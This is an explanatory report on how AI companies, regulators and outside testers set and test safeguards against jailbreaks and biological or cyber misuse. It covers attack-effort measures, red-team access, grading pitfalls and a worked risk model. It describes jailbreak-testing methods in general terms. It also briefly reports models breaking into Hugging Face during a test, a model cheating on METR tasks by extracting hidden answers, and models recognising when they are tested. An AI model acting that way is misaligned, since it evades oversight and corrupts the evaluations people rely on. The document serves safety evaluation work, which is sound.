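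A *checklist of required defences* avoids most of these numbers. An inspector can check whether a model has an output classifier, and a small developer learns what to build. However, a state-of-the-art classifier and a list of forbidden words would both meet the requirement. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the available defences but does not recommend an ideal combination. It explains that measuring how well they resist new attacks is still an active area of research.

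For a model that a company hosts, attacker effort is the best main measure, because testers can observe it and attackers have to spend it. An estimate of expected harm can then help decide how much effort is enough. The other two measures are useful as minimum requirements, because a model that fails them is probably not worth testing with an expensive red team.

### What the documents in force require

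The leading companies and the two outside organisations state their bars quite differently.

| Document | What it requires | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | A "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
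| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" | An internal governance body |
| UK AISI's principles | Requirements that the developer states for itself, with attackers and assumptions | The developer, preferably with outside review |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, July 2026 | No "known or readily discoverable" jailbreak of the listed kinds that reliably gets dangerous help | FAR.AI, through its own tests |

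OpenAI's framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold", but gives no thresholds. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts and safeguards that stop 99.9% could both "sufficiently minimize" the risk, depending on what the Safety Advisory Group believes about the attackers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". When OpenAI published the framework, it had no standard for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified one.

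Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" that users can't "reliably, sustainably" use jailbreaks to get around safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. Its own, more concrete plan is to keep its classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This is the closest thing to a testable standard in the three companies' documents, since someone could run the same attacks against the old and new systems. But the old classifiers stay the same while attackers improve, so a system that only matches them will offer less protection each year.

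Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework improved in 2026 but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same could fairly be said of the other two companies.

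The UK institute's principles describe how to write a standard. Their sample requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. On its own, that requirement would again mean "no jailbreaks", so how strict the standard is depends mostly on the attackers and assumptions it names.

### FAR.AI's minimum

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and with cyberattacks. FAR.AI broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. It tests 1,500 of these, 1,000 picked at random by a program and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. Other developers already use defences that stop such attacks, so FAR.AI argues that a failing model has weaknesses that better engineering would have prevented. Two of the four companies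 whose models it tested in July 2026 fell short of the standard.

The standard excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which FAR.AI considers too expensive to run at this scale. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, these attacks were the most effective against published defences. FAR.AI's 75% threshold also means that a jailbreak that works on 70% of the requests in every area wouldn't count against a model.

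The real threshold may be higher still. FAR.AI compared its automated scorer with human judgements and found that the scorer missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones. If these error rates were the same for all jailbreaks, one with a true success rate *p* would score 0.764*p* + 0.023(1 − *p*). To score 75%, it would have to work about 98% of the time. The rates probably vary, since the scorer missed a third of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity.

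These errors mostly make it easier for a model to pass, which is acceptable in a minimum standard. A model that fails almost certainly has inadequate safeguards, but a pass is only weak evidence that its safeguards are good. FAR.AI itself says that passing doesn't guarantee a model is secure.

### What the law adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed of the official texts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary but gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable risk, adding appropriate safeguards, and using those criteria to decide whether to go ahead. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they must set the criteria in advance and leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards.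 The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds define the harm, but not how well safeguards must prevent it. They are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code.

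New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

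None of the four sets a numerical bar for safeguards, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of hours to a universal jailbreak. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. This keeps the rules flexible while the science is young. It also means that a company can reduce its legal exposure by making vague promises, which are hard to break.

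Outside auditors would help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for rigorous third-party assessment. But an auditor checking whether risk is "acceptable" must either defer to the company's definition of acceptable or invent another. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

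### When another model is easier to misuse

Suppose a rival bookshop's chatbot reveals any ending to anyone who asks. The first shop could spend a lot of money on its own chatbot and annoy its customers with refusals, yet keep almost no endings secret. Some AI developers make a similar argument about marginal risk, which is the risk their model adds beyond that of existing models.

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 95 of 100 people who try to misuse it. If 80% of those 95 get the help they wanted from an equally capable model, 76 still succeed. The safeguards have then prevented only 19 cases of misuse, and legitimate users have also faced every false alarm. FAR.AI's results support the premise that people can switch to a less protected model, since the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

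All three companies allow for this argument. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether its own residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

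Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, and the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

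Each company could cite another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI partly prevents this by requiring its safeguards to remain stronger than the rival's. If two companies both follow this rule, only the one with stronger safeguards can relax them, and only while they remain stronger than the other's. Google DeepMind has no such condition. Even under OpenAI's rule, a single reckless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards most of the way to its level.

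The example also depends heavily on the 80% figure. Some attackers don't know which model is weakest, and some give up. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, others may attract the attention of security staff while they try one model after another. The alternative also has to be comparable at the particular task, and a developer releasing the world's most capable model can't claim that it is. A hosted rival may fix its safeguards next month, while a company that has let its own decline may need much longer to rebuild them.

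The argument is strongest for help that people can already get from a downloadable model, because nobody can take that model back. It is a poor reason to relax the safeguards on a leading hosted model. Either way, the company should first judge its model against a standard that doesn't depend on competitors, then state separately how much of an exception it is making. Otherwise readers can't tell whether "acceptable" means that the safeguards are good or that a competitor's are bad.

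### A standard for one harm

A company might write the following standard for a hosted model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | An attack with a known disease that could kill thousands of people |
| Attackers | Up to three people with undergraduate science degrees, $50,000, six months and twenty accounts, who may hire an expert jailbreaker |
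| Attackers not covered | Governments, and anyone who steals the model's weights |
| Help that matters | Accurate, specific help through most stages of the project, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| What counts as a universal jailbreak | One method that gets such help on at least 15 of 20 secret requests, as judged by biologists |
| Main bar | Skilled outside testers who can see the classifiers' verdicts find none in 2,600 hours |
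| Monitoring | In unannounced drills, staff restrict nine out of ten misused accounts within a day |
| Legitimate users | The system blocks no more than 3% of ordinary biology questions |
| If testers find one | The company fixes it and the hours start again from zero, at most twice |
| Rival models | Their weakness doesn't lower the bar |
| Where it applies | Ordinary accounts only, with a separate standard for vetted researchers |
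| Review | After six months, or sooner if the model changes or a new kind of attack appears |

The company bases its main standard on the attackers' budget of $50,000, which buys 250 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour. It wants to be 95% confident that someone searching for 250 hours has at most a 25% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a steady average rate, this requires about 2,600 hours of testing without finding one, or thirteen people working full time for five weeks. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about 7,100 hours and cost $1.4 million instead of $520,000. The company accepts 25% because its testers have better access than a criminal would, and because someone with a jailbreak would still have to get past the monitoring and succeed in the laboratory.

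The limit on restarts prevents the company from passing simply by repeating the test. A model that falls just short of the standard has a 5% chance of passing a 2,600-hour test. Three tries raise that chance to 14% even if the fixes between them don't make the model more robust, and with unlimited tries it would eventually pass.

The separate standard for vetted researchers follows a recommendation in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Companies often offer the same model with different safeguards to different users, so GovAI wants them to report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major version of the service. Otherwise, a company could judge the whole model by its best protected version.

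## Running the tests before release

The invented standard for biological weapons requires skilled outsiders to search for 2,600 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. To apply it, a company has to recruit those outsiders, decide what they may see, agree with them on what counts as success, and fix what they find. It also has to make sure it releases the version they tested, which is harder than it sounds.

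### Choosing the testers

If the programmer who wrote the bookshop's rule against changed titles also tests it, they will probably try dozens of changed titles, see them all fail, and be satisfied. People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it, and they want it to work. That may be why so many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their designers' own tests.

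The main test should therefore be run by people who didn't build the safeguards and don't answer to whoever is in charge of the launch. The developer's own red team is still useful, because it can start months earlier and run searches that few others could afford. But even OpenAI's huge automated search of GPT-5.6 missed jailbreaks that the UK institute found.

For the private part of that testing, OpenAI chose four organisations that it had worked with over many launches. They already knew its categories of harm and how its safeguards worked, and they combined human experts with automated methods. The drawback of using the same testers repeatedly is that the developer has had several launches to learn their habits, and the testers may be hoping for more work.

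A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and it can draw on its country's knowledge of real attackers. Public contests bring in far more people and a wider range of ideas. A contest in November 2026 attracted 4,508 participants, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's public record of its safety tests on AI models. But a developer can't sensibly show thousands of strangers how its classifiers work.

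For a model that could do serious harm, the best choice is probably one team that knows the safeguards well and another that has never seen them. The first team will waste less time, and the second is more likely to try attacks nobody at the company has thought of.

### Giving testers more than an attacker would have

In 2025, the UK institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the access the institute received. Besides weakened models and exemption from bans, the institute got unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also built special test versions in response to the testers' findings.

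The best argument for giving testers help that no criminal gets, though it may seem unfair to the developer, is that testers have so little time. If 2,000 people each spend ten hours attacking a model after its release, they spend 20,000 hours in total, compared with 2,600 for the testers in the invented standard. If seeing the classifiers' verdicts makes testers five times as productive, they can do as much in those 2,600 hours as they could in 13,000 hours without the verdicts. The factor of five is a guess, but without some such advantage the testers have little hope of keeping up.

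Access also lets testers find weaknesses that another safeguard hides. If a classifier blocks every attempt, testers cannot see how the model would have responded. A safeguard that works only while its rules are secret could also fail suddenly, because attackers may soon learn those rules. Employees change jobs, documents leak, and people who try often enough can work out roughly where the boundaries are.

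| Access | What it is good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account, with bans in force | Seeing what a criminal would face | Testers spend much of their time guessing and replacing accounts |
| A copy of the product that shows the classifiers' verdicts | Finding weak points quickly | Makes attacks look easier than they are |
| The product with one safeguard switched off | Testing the safeguards behind it | Doesn't measure the whole system |
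| A model with few or no refusals | Testing classifiers alone, and measuring what an unprotected model can do | Dangerous if it gets out |

Testers can use more than one of these. They can develop a jailbreak with every advantage, then check whether the finished version still works from an ordinary account. They should also count the warnings they set off while developing it. OpenAI reports that towards the end of the 2025 tests, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and set off many warnings on the way. OpenAI concludes that it would probably have caught and banned a malicious user who tried the same thing.

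This makes a vague advantage specific enough for a company to compare with its standard. Suppose that developing a jailbreak sets off 400 warnings and the company bans an account after 20 of them. An attacker would then need about 20 accounts, which is the number the invented standard allows. The bans would do little to stop an attacker who can get 100 accounts.

Powerful models with weakened safeguards need a secure test environment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that during a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models, acting without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

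### Fixing the time and budget

The four private organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026 until its launch in July. OpenAI does not say how many testers took part or how many hours they worked, so it is hard to tell how much testing was done. Over five weeks of full-time work, the four organisations would have put in 1,600 hours in total with two people each, or 8,000 with ten each. For the biology safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a more useful figure of more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

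Testing time can also run out before the testers understand what they have found. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to attackers. After more analysis, its team found a way to combine them with another kind of attack. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. With less time to test, the team would have recorded both flaws as harmless.

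Many testers now have less time than they used to. Some told Axios that they get days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model that caps how much they can send, which can limit testing as much as the lack of time. In Anthropic's test of its newest classifiers, participants made about 198,000 attempts. A team that can send 5,000 requests a day would need about forty days to match that.

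A company can require a fixed total number of hours of testing, which makes planning easy, or a fixed number of hours since the team last found a jailbreak. The second rule is better, because finding a jailbreak on the last afternoon is a strong reason to keep testing. But it can take much longer. Under the invented standard, thirteen people need five weeks for one attempt, and the company may restart the count twice. If they find a jailbreak at the end of each of the first two attempts, the testing takes fifteen weeks, even if the fixes take no time. A company that has already announced a launch in six weeks has time for only one full attempt.

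How a company pays its testers also affects what they look for. Paying for each jailbreak encourages them to report many versions of the same idea, while paying by the hour gives them no special reason to find anything. An hourly rate with a bonus for each clearly different jailbreak reduces both problems.

### Defining a successful attack

For GPT-5.6, the private testers had to get prohibited answers to several example requests. OpenAI judged the answers by separate written criteria for biology and cybersecurity, then tried the attacks that passed on longer hacking tests. This order makes sense because the first check takes less work than the second. But a badly chosen first check can rule out attacks that would have done well on the second.

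A strict pass mark for jailbreaks can easily hide a dangerous one. Suppose a jailbreak works on any given request 70% of the time. It has about a 42% chance of succeeding on at least 15 out of 20 requests, but only a 6% chance of succeeding on eight out of eight. It would be just as useful to someone planning a crime under either pass mark. Testers should therefore report the score of every serious attack, even if the company's standard needs a line between passing and failing.

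A developer that writes all of the test requests may choose the kinds of harm it has worked hardest to block, perhaps without meaning to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems, notes that protection can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A sensible compromise is to have the developer write half of the requests and outside experts write the rest, and to keep the experts' half secret from the people who build the safeguards.

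### Checking that the jailbroken model still works

Imagine a jailbreak that gets the bookshop's chatbot to reveal the ending of any detective story, but leaves it so confused that it always blames the butler. The website of endings would not attract many readers. An attack that makes a model incompetent matters less than one that leaves its abilities intact, so testers need to measure how much ability survives:

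*R* = (score with the jailbreak) / (score without it)

Testers have to switch off blocking when measuring both scores, because otherwise they can't tell whether the safeguards stopped a task or the model failed at it. For OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, *R* was 0.99. GovAI recommends that companies routinely report how models perform when someone bypasses their safeguards, and how easy those safeguards are to bypass.

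Short tests can miss a drop in accuracy that ruins a long project. Suppose a model normally gets each step right 99% of the time, a jailbreak lowers that to 97%, and the project needs 100 correct steps in a row. On a test of single steps, *R* is 0.98, so the jailbreak appears to barely affect the model's accuracy. But the chance of finishing the project falls from about 37% to about 5%. This is a good reason to use tasks with hundreds of steps, as OpenAI did.

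A test can also be too easy to show whether a jailbreak has made a model less capable. A model that scores 95% both with and without a jailbreak may have lost abilities that the test doesn't require. Harder tests can be expensive. EquiStamp, a company that tests models, told Axios that a client had asked it for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

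The ability a model loses when jailbroken probably gives more protection in biology than in hacking. A hacker can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works. If a weakened model produces working code only 30% of the time, five independent tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. But a novice with a flawed laboratory procedure may not discover the mistake for weeks, and may never work out which step was wrong. A company could reasonably find the same value of *R* more reassuring in biology than in hacking, though it should still try to fix the jailbreak.

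The institute gives a similar warning about its own results, which show how often a jailbroken model complies with harmful requests but not whether a novice could use the answers.

### Measuring the effort

Testers should record how many expert hours, requests and warnings each jailbreak took, how much computing it used, and what they could see. Most published figures cover only one or two of these.

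| Measure | Published results | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak, from the UK institute | 10 minutes for one model, over 7 hours for another released six months later | Computing costs, differences in skill, and work by whoever first published an attack |
| Cost of finding one with FAR.AI's toolkit | $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol | The toolkit itself, and attacks that adapt to the model's responses |
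| Share of attempts that succeed, from Gray Swan | For biology, 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon | How long an attack takes to find, and whether it works on other requests |

Of the institute's two models, the second took about 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse as the first. The jailbreaks were similarly effective, and the first model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%. But the ten minutes spent on the first model went on finding and applying a published attack, which may have taken its inventor days, while the time for the second includes inventing a new attack. The factor of 40 therefore measures how much harder the task became for someone who could use everything already known. That is the right comparison for a criminal, but it exaggerates how much stronger the safeguards became.

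The trend also comes from one pair of models. The UK AI Security Institute measured a tenfold gap between two companies' biology safeguards, and a thirtyfold gap between biology and other harms on a single model. Someone choosing a model today would learn more from these gaps than from the trend. All the times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours.

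FAR.AI's comparison has the advantage that every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for each of the two weaker models. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all the kinds of harm tested and $24 for cybersecurity. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models, if one exists.

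According to The Cognitive Revolution, these figures cover the fees for using the models, so they leave out the labour of building the toolkit. They can also be too high. The institute's six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200 at $200 an hour. GPT-5.5 is a different model, and the institute had better access than a criminal would, but the comparison suggests that a skilled person can be much cheaper than a program that combines known techniques. In FAR.AI's own tests, using an expert's judgement to choose attacks produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

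Gray Swan updates its tracker as new models appear, so it covers models that the other two comparisons don't. As of early December 2026, it lists results for 54 models on each of its tests of chemical and biological misuse. In chemistry, attacks succeeded on 1.4% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests and keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

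But a success rate per attempt averages over attackers of very different ability. In the November contest, participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. If these successful participants sent half of the messages, their success rate was about 5.5%. A company worried about skilled attackers should want the rate for this group, which the overall average does not show.

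The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is still the most useful of the three measures, if the testers also report what access they had and which warnings they set off. The other two are better for comparing companies, because the institute doesn't name the models in its figures.

### Fixing, retesting and checking what ships

A developer can fix jailbreaks as the testers report them or wait until the test is over. OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-5.6. In 2025, it met the institute about once a week and changed the safeguards between rounds of testing. The institute thought this substantially strengthened them. The disadvantage is that nobody tests the final version for long. The month of private testing covered a series of slightly different systems, and the one OpenAI launched had existed only since the last change.

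A company can get the benefits of both methods by fixing things quickly in the early rounds, then freezing the whole system for the last round. If it changes anything during that round, even a classifier's threshold, the round starts again. The original testers should rerun their own jailbreaks, since they know best how to adjust them, and other testers should look for new ones.

The last step can go wrong, as it did with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used software tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave the institute a new version to test. That version had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify whether the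 final safeguards worked.

The changes may have completely stopped the jailbreak by launch, but the institute that had shown the old safeguards failed did not get to confirm whether the new ones held. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside campaigns. This is some evidence that the final safeguards were working, but other people had found those jailbreaks.

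Rerunning an existing jailbreak takes far less time than inventing one. Once OpenAI had corrected the configuration, the institute could probably have repeated its attack within a day. Looking for new weaknesses in the changed system would have taken longer, but repeating the attack would at least have shown whether it still worked.

To avoid this problem, a company can give the testers a written list of everything in the version it plans to release: the model, each classifier and its threshold, the policy wording, and the settings of every product that will use them. Before the last round, the testers send a few hundred requests to both the test version and the release version and compare the responses. If the responses differ, the testers should find out why before they spend five weeks testing the wrong version. On launch day, they repeat the comparison from an ordinary account.

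The settings matter because harmful content sometimes never reaches the classifiers. In 2025, the institute found product settings that let such content in or out without triggering any checks. OpenAI credits this discovery to end-to-end testing, in which testers attack the complete product as a user would. The private testers of GPT-5.6 used a special connection that imitated the product's behaviour. It made it easy to show them the classifiers' verdicts, but its settings could still differ from the product's.

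Even if the tested system exactly matches the released one, the match may not last. SecureBio tracks how often models refuse dangerous biology requests. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the scores change from one day to the next, and SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. Every test result should therefore include a date and a version.

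### How a good result can mislead

A test can make safeguards look better than they are even when everyone involved is honest.

| What goes wrong | Why the result looks too good | What a reader can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The testers stop before they understand the system | Hours of testing on the final version |
| Familiar attacks | The developer has already trained its safeguards on them | Results from new testers who adapt their attacks |
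| A different configuration | The test version has a protection that the product lacks | A rerun from an ordinary account after launch |
| Lenient grading | Graders count a useful partial answer as a refusal | A sample of answers that outside experts have marked |
| Control over publication | The developer can leave out bad results | A separate statement from the testers, with the terms they agreed to |

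The way a test is graded can greatly change its result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either number reliable. It was testing ability rather than safeguards, but many jailbreak tests use the same kind of automatically scored task. If a jailbroken model finds the answer key instead of hacking its target, the scorer may record a dangerous success that never happened. An overly strict grader makes the opposite mistake when it counts an incomplete answer as a failed attack, even though an attacker could have finished it without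 help.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. If this makes a model refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, its safeguards will look stronger than they are. Testers can reduce this risk by making their requests resemble real ones, including the spelling mistakes.

The developer's control over publication is harder to deal with, because the developer also controls access. Companies choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers have to "stay on their good side", in Chan's words. Chan thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access.

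For its work on GPT-5.6, for example, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

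Developers have good reasons to review these reports, because a careless one could reveal trade secrets or a working jailbreak. They also don't always hide bad news. OpenAI, for example, published the UK institute's expectation that more jailbreaks would be found in GPT-5.6. But a reader who sees a favourable report can't tell whether there was also an unfavourable one.

FAR.AI and Gray Swan largely avoid this problem by testing models that are already on sale. They don't need a developer's permission to publish, but they can't warn anyone before launch, and they see much less of how the safeguards work. For a dangerous model, a company also needs testers with private access. It can make their findings more credible by agreeing in advance that they will publish how long they searched, whether they found a universal jailbreak, and whether they tested the final version. The company could still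 remove details that would help an attacker, as long as the report shows where it did so.

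## From test results to a release decision

After testing, someone at the company has to decide whether to approve the model's release. That person needs to know how many people the release might hurt, but the testers report how many hours a jailbreak took and how many prohibited questions the model then answered. Estimating harm from those results requires several assumptions that no red team can check.

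*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere, sets out these assumptions in order. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards bring the risk below a stated threshold.

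### From hours of testing to a risk estimate

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's project, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. If a request is too dangerous to show to testers, the experts can replace it with a safer one, as long as the developer has trained its safeguards to refuse the replacement just as thoroughly.

The testers then try to get the model to answer the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The curve climbs slowly against good safeguards, because each request needs fresh work. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, the curve rises steeply, because the remaining requests take only minutes.

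That jump could exaggerate the danger. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and its experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. A tester with a new universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before the next retraining, so during the test the developer also retrains after every three fulfilled requests.

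Account bans need a separate adjustment, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds the time it would take to replace it to the time they spent testing. A second team estimates the replacement time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods, such as stolen identities, that the team can't use. If a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost six accounts, each taking 8 hours to replace, the curve shows 88 hours.

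The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. It then has to estimate how many attackers would persist for that long. Let *p*₁(*t*) be the chance that someone who spends time *t* on the project succeeds with an unprotected model, and *p*₂(*t*) the chance with the protected one. A user who makes *Q* useful requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests if there are no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*), which comes from the testers' curves. The model assumes that

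*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker makes the same progress, but later. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, the attacker can get two a day, and getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 30 without the safeguards. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, the safeguards stop four out of five of those who would otherwise have got all 60 answers.

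The expected harm per year with the protected model is

*R*₂ = *aD* ∫ *p*₂(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the same thing for a world without the model, using the success rates of people who have no help from it. The difference is the harm that the release adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the model uses the unprotected model's success rates, apparently by mistake.) If the difference is above the threshold, the developer doesn't release the model.

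After a release, the testers keep working, and the developer promises to correct any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers with the jailbreak still had a long project to finish.

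A month would be much too slow if an attacker could do the damage in a few days or with a few requests, and the researchers leave that problem open. The method is therefore better suited to threats like a slow biological project than to cyberattacks. This limitation matters for GPT-5.6, because the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported in it were all in cybersecurity.

The finished safety case is a tree of claims. For example, the claim that the tests don't overstate the safeguards depends on four others: that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones, that the testers are more capable than the expected attackers, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A critic can challenge any of these and see which other claims depend on it. But for several important claims, including that the requests are representative,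 the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", and laying out the claims in a tree doesn't make that judgement any more reliable, though it does show where the case relies on it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and replaces the curves with three groups of people. Suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a model for a biological attack.

| Group | People a year | Share who get past the safeguards | Number who get through |
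|---|---|---|---|
| Give up early (80%) | 160 | 5% | 8 |
| Persist (15%) | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Persist for a long time (5%) | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 10% | 20 |

The people who give up early account for more of the successes than either of the other groups because there are so many of them. Easy-to-add measures that deter casual users are therefore worth having, although the few who persist are probably more likely to go through with an attack.

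Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works for everybody until the company fixes it. It makes no difference to the 20 who would have got through anyway, but the other 180 succeed if they try while it works. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, about one extra person gets through every two days. That adds about 5 people if the fix takes 10 days, and about 30 if it takes 60.

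Suppose also that the model's help raises each person's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 2,000, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people on average. Each person who gets through then adds half an expected death. The expected harm is 10 deaths a year without the universal jailbreak, 12.5 if the company fixes it in 10 days, and 25 if the fix takes 60 days.

With a threshold of 15 deaths, set before testing, the company could release the model only if it expected to fix such a jailbreak within about 20 days. If there were two such jailbreaks a year, it would have about 10 days to fix each. Writing down a number like this is uncomfortable, but a company that releases such a model accepts some number of deaths even if it never states one.

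The next table starts from the 10-day fix, with 12.5 expected deaths, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range of guesses | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model's help raises the chance of an attack | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 | 1.2 to 125 |
| Deaths in an average attack | 200 to 5,000 | 2.5 to 62 |
| People who would try | 50 to 800 | 3 to 50 |
| Days until the fix | 1 to 60 | 10 to 25 |
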